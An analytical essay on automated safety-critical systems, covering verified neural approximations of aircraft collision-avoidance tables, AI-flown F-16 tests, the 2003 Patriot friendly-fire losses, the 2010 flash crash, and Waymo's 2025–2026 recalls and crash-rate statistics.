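Suppose two aircraft are converging, and the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 1 point to an alert. An alert now leaves a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, so its expected penalty is 2 points. If the system waits, the other aircraft turns away nine times in ten. In the remaining case, an alert at the next step leaves a risk of 5 in 10,000, so the expected penalty is 6 points. Waiting therefore has an average penalty of 0.6 points, so the table entry is "wait".

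Suppose that at the next step the other aircraft would turn away only three times in ten, and that alerting one step later would carry a penalty of 11. Waiting again would then carry an expected penalty of 7.7, which is more than the 6 for alerting now, so the entry is "alert".

The timing of the alert follows from the model's probabilities and the judgement that one collision is as bad as 10,000 alerts, rather than from a rule that an engineer wrote. Anyone who objects to the timing can therefore argue about those numbers. In flight, the computer only looks up an entry in a table. People specified the model that produced the table, so it is not a learned policy, although they estimated some of the model's probabilities from recorded flights.

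The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needed a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks took up less than three megabytes. But a network only approximates the table, and nobody can check it by reading its parameters. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a program that can prove statements about such networks.

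Each hidden unit in these networks outputs $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. Take a network with two such units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

The network's output never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between 0 and 3. When $x$ is below 1, the second unit outputs zero, so $f(x) = x$. When $x$ is 1 or more, both units are active, so $f(x) = x - (x-1) = 1$. This proves the limit holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, which no amount of testing could do.

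Each unit can double the number of cases. One ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which gives up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the main obstacle. Reluplex lets units temporarily break the $\max$ rule while it solves the linear part of the problem. It then repairs them one by one, splitting a unit into two cases only if it has to. It could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls it sound and complete, meaning its answers are correct and, with enough time, it always reaches one.

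This approach suits ACAS Xu because the input is a few numbers with plain meanings. Engineers can state precisely that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. To do the same for a car's camera, they would first need a formula for which combinations of a million pixels show a pedestrian. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, but it doesn't provide this formula.

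### Learned policies in the air

The clearest flight tests of learned policies use the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. AI agents flew it with a safety pilot aboard in December 2022, under a programme of the US defence research agency (DARPA, 2023). The team reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres. They then moved on to nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. *Flying* reported that the AI kept to all the training rules.

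The safeguard Edwards Air Force Base describes is safety pilots who could disengage the AI independently, though they never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, two aircraft 610 metres apart on a collision course would meet in 1.1 seconds. Even drivers watching the road take longer than that on average to resume control. Test pilots expecting trouble are surely faster, but a rule-based limit on distance would be a better safeguard in that last second.

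DefenseScoop reports that in one of the latest experiments, the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data. Real sensor data make the tests more like the problem a self-driving car faces, but 27 intercepts are too few to show much about rare failures. The testers also chose the airspace, the opponent and the rules in advance, so the tests included little that was new to the system.

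### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, where it has many more opportunities to hit the wrong target. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for the Army over 35 years, warned of this risk in an unpublished paper in 1992.

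During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened. The battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The battery sent an electronic identification request, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

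The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A person decided to fire, with almost no information that could have contradicted the computer.

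After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

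The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley's account reflects worse on the design, because in it the precaution itself turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who was arguably another moral crumple zone, but Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted.

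The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, at least eight of them successfully. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a total of 11 engagements by US units. Two of these were mistakes, which is roughly one for every 20,000 coalition flights but 18 per cent of the engagements, because enemy missiles were so rare.

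That total combines targets engaged as ballistic missiles with those engaged as anti-radiation missiles, and the results for the two differed. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill ten people and a mistaken launch would kill two. Firing then minimises expected deaths if the target has more than a one in six chance of being real. Nine of the ten targets that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were real, so firing quickly at them was defensible. The only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish a rate, but the British inquiry thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much narrower, to reflect the known Iraqi threat.

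The danger was already known. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley reports that operational tests had revealed classification errors, and that the Army neither fully corrected them nor taught crews about them. Nobody had prepared for a silent transponder, missing codes, a cut-off battery and a steep enough descent all at once.

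Both official and internal reviews recommended more human control. An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), advised crews to operate the system manually and to avoid leaving batteries to work alone. After the second loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because there were no more missiles to intercept.

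More human control also requires people who can use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He reports that the Army has since changed its training and added oversight, but that similar errors still occur when a test departs from its script. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2024, a Navy investigation partly blamed rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

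### Five seconds without trades

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. A fund manager had used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

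The rule is sensible in an ordinary market, where high volume means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-speed trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised volume without a matching rise in lasting demand. If volume rose from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 3,600 a minute instead of 900. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm it sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the level that morning. Like Cruise's pull-over rule, this rule was readable but relied on an assumption that no longer held.

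The price then fell 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. This set off an automatic safeguard that stops trading for five seconds when the next trades would move the price by more than a set amount, which is 6 points for the E-mini. *The Flash Crash* explains that traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange's computer executes none of them. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points.

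The original seller's program kept selling after the pause, until 2:51, even as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The recovery must therefore have come from buyers returning. A single event can't prove that the pause brought them back, but the pause probably helped, because the price turned so soon afterwards.

Five seconds is hardly enough for human judgement. In the takeover experiments, people could react in that time but often did not yet understand the scene. The pause mainly let buy orders accumulate, many of them presumably from other programs. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

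Individual shares had no coordinated pause of this kind, and a few traded for as little as one cent. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges worked out limits on how far a share's price could move before trading in it stopped. The first version, introduced that June, stopped trading for five minutes, long enough for people to find out whether a price reflected news or a malfunction. The exchanges also cancelled trades at the most extreme prices, a remedy that has no equivalent in traffic.

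### How far away is a safe state?

How useful a fallback is depends on whether a safe state exists and how quickly the system can reach it. The table uses the earlier figures for the car and the diving fighter.

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | No trades | Almost none | Linked markets may go on trading |
| Car at 50 km/h | Standing still | 2 seconds of braking | Following traffic, or a bad place to stop |
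| Diving fighter | Level flight | About 4 seconds | Somebody must keep flying |
| Patriot battery | None, if a missile may be coming | – | Waiting and firing can both kill |

A needless trading pause delays traders by five seconds, so an exchange can tolerate many false alarms. An air defence battery may kill an aircrew if it launches needlessly, and the people it protects may die if it wrongly holds fire. Giving a person a veto helps only if that person has information the computer lacks and enough time to use it.

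Where no safe state exists, most of the protection has to be in place before the split-second decision. The British review of the Tornado loss recommended that every aircraft test its identification signal with a control authority after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either measure might have saved the Tornado without anyone having to make a better decision in the last minute.

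A car on a quiet street is more like the exchange, which can halt trading, while a car in a motorway tunnel with a failed sensor is more like the fighter, because it may have to keep moving before it can stop safely. A car can stop sooner if it is driving more slowly, whereas pilots gain time from height. In the dive described earlier, starting 125 metres higher gives the pilot one more second.

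## What has happened when driverless fleets met situations they were not prepared for?

A car on a city street can usually stop and wait, but in many of Waymo's recent failures the car kept moving, or stopped correctly and then set off too soon. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five recalls that each covered most or all of its fleet. Waymo owns the cars, so it usually carries out these recalls by updating their software or limiting where they may drive. It also files a report with NHTSA, the federral road-safety regulator, explaining each defect. These reports are the best public evidence of what the software did, though outsiders rarely have the data to check them.

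| Situation | Did the car recognise it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus, autumn 2025 | Yes | It wrongly judged that it was in the bus's way, and moved |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | It slowed but did not stop |
| Closed freeway ramps, April 2026 | No | It drove past the signs |
| Coned-off freeway lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | It missed the closure, ranked another hazard above it, or both |
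| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Yes | It stopped obeying once it could no longer see him |
| Police slowing freeway traffic, November 2026 | Unclear | It tried to pass them |

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

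The car therefore misjudged what the bus was about to do and wrongly ranked moving aside above waiting for the stop arm. Waymo fixed the ranking, which seems better than fixing the prediction because a car that always waits for the arm is safe even when its prediction is wrong. The case also resembles Henry Liu's seesaw problem, because the feature had caused no such behaviour until engineers changed another part of the software, presumably to improve it.

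This explanation covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but by 1 December the Austin and Atlanta school districts had together counted 26 illegal passes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the Atlanta cases went back to May, months before the release that Waymo blamed. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's twentieth illegal pass came after the fix had reached every car. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and says the company refused.

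On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant mistakenly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

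Up to that point the car had been properly cautious, stopping and asking for help. But one wrong answer was enough to override its correct decision to stop. Waiting another half minute for a second opinion would have done almost no harm, whereas driving on could have killed a child. An answer that lets a stopped car drive on should therefore need stronger support than one that keeps it waiting.

### Water the car had detected

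On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Better detection alone would not have fixed this defect. Waymo does not explain why the car only slowed, but the report limits the problem to faster roads, where stopping in the lane is also dangerous. Slowing down is often a sensible compromise when it is unclear what lies ahead, because most impacts do less harm at lower speed. But deep water can carry a car away at any speed, so a planner that had learned to slow for uncertain hazards would have chosen the wrong action.

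Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. But in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the work zone "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger during one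 such incident in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead.

The two faults joined by "and/or" are hard to separate. Suppose a planner ranks paths by the harm they could do to people it has detected, as the Munich planner does. An empty lane behind plastic cones then scores as nearly free of risk, while a path near a lorry merging from the other side scores badly. A human driver stays out of the closed lane because cones mean that somebody may be working further along. Software that doesn't represent that meaning will rank the closed lane as safer. Whether Waymo's planner works this way is conjecture.

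Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November they entered closed lanes eight more times, including on 5 November, when three cars drove into a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the area where its cars could drive, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the filing, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Three more cars entered a coned-off area on 9 November.

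California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company then stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its recall for closed lanes, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

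None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury, but 11 is too few to show that the risk was low. If each incursion had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incursions.

Of the 24 incursions in the two recalls, 18 happened on four days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next, whereas a second human driver may well read it correctly. The operator could prevent repeats by closing a stretch of road to all its other cars as soon as one has gone wrong there.

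Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* cites Philip Koopman's suggestion to The Verge that Waymo's cars have trouble with details such as a gap between two cones because the company is moving towards end-to-end learning. He may be right, but the recall reports do not identify which parts of the software were learned, and a hand-written rule about cones would also fail if the car misread them. Clubic's other explanation, speed, is easier to verify. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car travels about 150 metres in the 5.3 seconds that a remote answer took in the earlier example, whereas in a city it could have waited at the kerb.

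### Instructions from police

On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from an accident or debris. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him. He stayed behind the police car anyway, because an officer weaving with the lights on clearly didn't want anyone to pass. The Waymo presumably detected the police cars as objects to avoid but didn't recognize that they were there to hold it back.

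A second recall filed on 19 November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. In May a Waymo correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction ahead looked clear, and the car set off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Like the Uber software in Tempe and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, the Waymo had lost track of something it had already detected. An instruction to stop applies until someone lifts it, so the software has to store it between planning cycles. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

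### Rare, but hardly new

An engineer could have listed every one of these situations before the first car carried a passenger. School buses run every weekday in term time, road works are common, and San Antonio floods regularly. Traffic breaks are routine on Californian freeways, though they may puzzle someone from another state. These situations are rare only per mile driven, and some are not very rare even by that measure.

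Still, a familiar kind of event can take an unfamiliar form, such as cones that close the next lane but leave a gap wide enough for a car. An earlier Waymo case was closer to being truly new. In December 2023, two of the company's cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an odd angle. The software mispredicted its path because the pickup was facing one way and moving another. Towed vehicles are common, though, and only the angle was unusual.

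The recalls provide much more evidence about rare events than about novel ones. That is more worrying in one respect, because developers can prepare for rare events, and Waymo has more driving data and experience than any US competitor.

Other operators have had comparable failures. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of them in Las Vegas mispredicted the movement of a car approaching from a driveway. In August 2025, a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing, China, fell into a construction pit with a passenger inside, who was not seriously hurt. Too little is public about the crash to tell whether the car failed to detect the barriers or misjudged them. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, which is too early to show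 how the car compares with others. Waymo accounts for most of the public record partly because it drives the most, so another operator's shorter list of known failures is poor evidence that its software is better.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) describes the injuries as minor. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

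At the braking rate used earlier, 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. A driver who hit the child at 14 mph would have braked for only the last 1.3 metres, starting about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. That difference is believable, given the reaction times of people and machines. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, hitting the child at 6 mph instead of 14 cut the energy by more than 80 per cent. In this case the decision did have to come within a fraction of a second, and the car probably did better than most people would have.

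However, the model holds the car's initial speed fixed at 17 mph. If the car had started braking at the same distance but at 12 mph (19 km/h), it would have stopped after about 2 metres, without hitting the child. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with double-parked vehicles and other children nearby. Many human drivers would have gone faster than 17 mph there, but a careful one might have gone slower. Comparing reactions cannot settle which of these drivers the car should match.

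In most of the recalled cases, by contrast, the computer had plenty of time. The cars at the school buses were often standing still, and faster reactions would not have helped any of them.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo regularly compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By November 2026 it was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

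The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method most fully. The researchers, all from Waymo, took the company's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and human crashes from police records for the same areas, leaving out freeways. They raised the human rate for injury crashes because people often do not report minor crashes to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

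The correction for unreported crashes is the most debatable step, but it hardly affects serious crashes, which the police nearly always record. The method behind the serious-injury figure is therefore less open to dispute, although the figure is based on far fewer crashes.

These comparisons are only partly independent of the company. Waymo's staff chose the method and supplied the mileage, but the crash reports are public, so anyone can check the count. A 2024 study that Waymo wrote with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than people. The newsletter's author has also written about Waymo for Ars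 Technica, so the two analyses may not be fully independent of each other.

Raw crash counts are much less useful. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to *California to Waymo* (2026) in the truckers' magazine Land Line. But Waymo drives by far the most driverless miles in the state, and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the company was adding cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

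On the whole, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on ordinary streets. That evidence does not cover freeways, where the public service had run for only a year, with two long interruptions.

### How many miles would be enough?

Evidence about deaths accumulates much more slowly. If deaths occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a spotless record is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

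$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone and needed other methods as well. To show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph more than 12 years. A fleet that was only 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating it.

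Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and Waymo had passed 200 million miles by 2026, so the first target of 273 million miles without a death is within reach. But one death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. Waymo's record includes deaths if every fatal crash counts, whoever caused it. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

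The 11 billion miles are needed because the assumed improvement is small. If a fleet had 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, 570 million miles would be enough for a better than 85 per cent chance of showing that it was safer. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in them can be detected over even fewer miles. If a fleet had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have caused 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 82 to 99 per cent.

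All this assumes that the software stays the same, but it changes. The faulty school-bus software reached most cars in mid-September, and the fix began on 5 November. The fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in late 2025. Having no deaths over that distance would rule out only death rates above 21 per 100 million miles, almost 20 times the human rate.

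Restarting the mile count with every release would make it impossible to prove safety, and would be too strict, since most of the software carries over. Adding all the miles together assumes that each release is at least as safe as the one before. That is plausible for crashes as a whole, because a large decline in safety would soon show up. It was false for school buses, and the millions of miles driven before September did not show how the new release would behave around them.

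### A good average and a repeated failure

A fleet's overall injury rate per mile is a sum over the situations it meets:

$$R = \sum_k f_k\,r_k$$

where $f_k$ is how often situation $k$ occurs per mile and $r_k$ is the probability that it ends with someone injured. A situation with a small $f_k$ can have a very bad $r_k$ and hardly change the total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has 72, which is 82 per cent fewer. Over that distance the fleet comes upon 10,000 closed lanes and enters one in a hundred of them. One in 50 of those entries injures somebody, so closed lanes account for two of the fleet's 72 crashes. Human drivers enter only one closed lane in 10,000. The fleet therefore enters closed lanes 100 times as often as people do, but fixing the fault completely would raise its overall advantage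 only from 82 to 82.5 per cent. Waymo's safety statistics can therefore be accurate even if the DMV's complaint is justified.

The average also does not show who bears the risk. Most of the benefit in this example goes to passengers, other drivers and pedestrians on ordinary streets, while the extra danger falls on people who work behind cones and rely on drivers to stay out. This exchange would be acceptable if only total harm counted, but it might violate a limit on the risk to each person.

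But nobody has to choose between the two groups, because Waymo can keep its cars off freeways while it repairs the fault and still run them on the streets where their record is good. California's order requires roughly this. Although the overall crash rate is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, it does little to justify leaving a known fault in it. Waymo has tended to cite the overall rate when reporters asked about a particular failure.

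### Correcting failures one recall at a time

Hogan expects Waymo's cars to become good citizens "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. Fleets have an advantage in learning this way, because a software update reaches thousands of cars within days, while a person who learns to respect a traffic break improves only their own driving.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the school-bus recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed what the recall did not. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can be cited only if someone records it.

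A recall corrects only the version of a problem that engineers have found. The June update addressed the closures that the cars had mishandled in Phoenix and the Bay Area, but cars still entered closed lanes in October. The restriction of 6 November failed within three days, probably because it could only keep cars away from closures that Waymo knew about or anticipated. Banning freeway driving altogether works because the car does not have to recognise closures. It also reduces service the most, so a company has an incentive to try narrower remedies first.

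Showing that a particular repair has worked is much easier than getting evidence about deaths, because the $3/n$ rule applies to encounters as well as miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. A fleet of several thousand cars could probably collect those within a school term, and engineers could replay the recordings in simulation before each new release. Encounters at the same stop on the same morning would count for less, since the cars tend to make the same mistakes.

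Regulators could therefore ask how many school buses, closed lanes and police signals the cars have met since each repair, and how many they handled wrongly. Citations and incident reports give only a partial count of the errors and no count of the encounters. California has asked Waymo to show, before its cars return to the freeway, that they can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. If the current software handled a few thousand closures correctly, supervised by the specialists who now sit behind the wheel, that would be better evidence than another hundred million miles on open roads.
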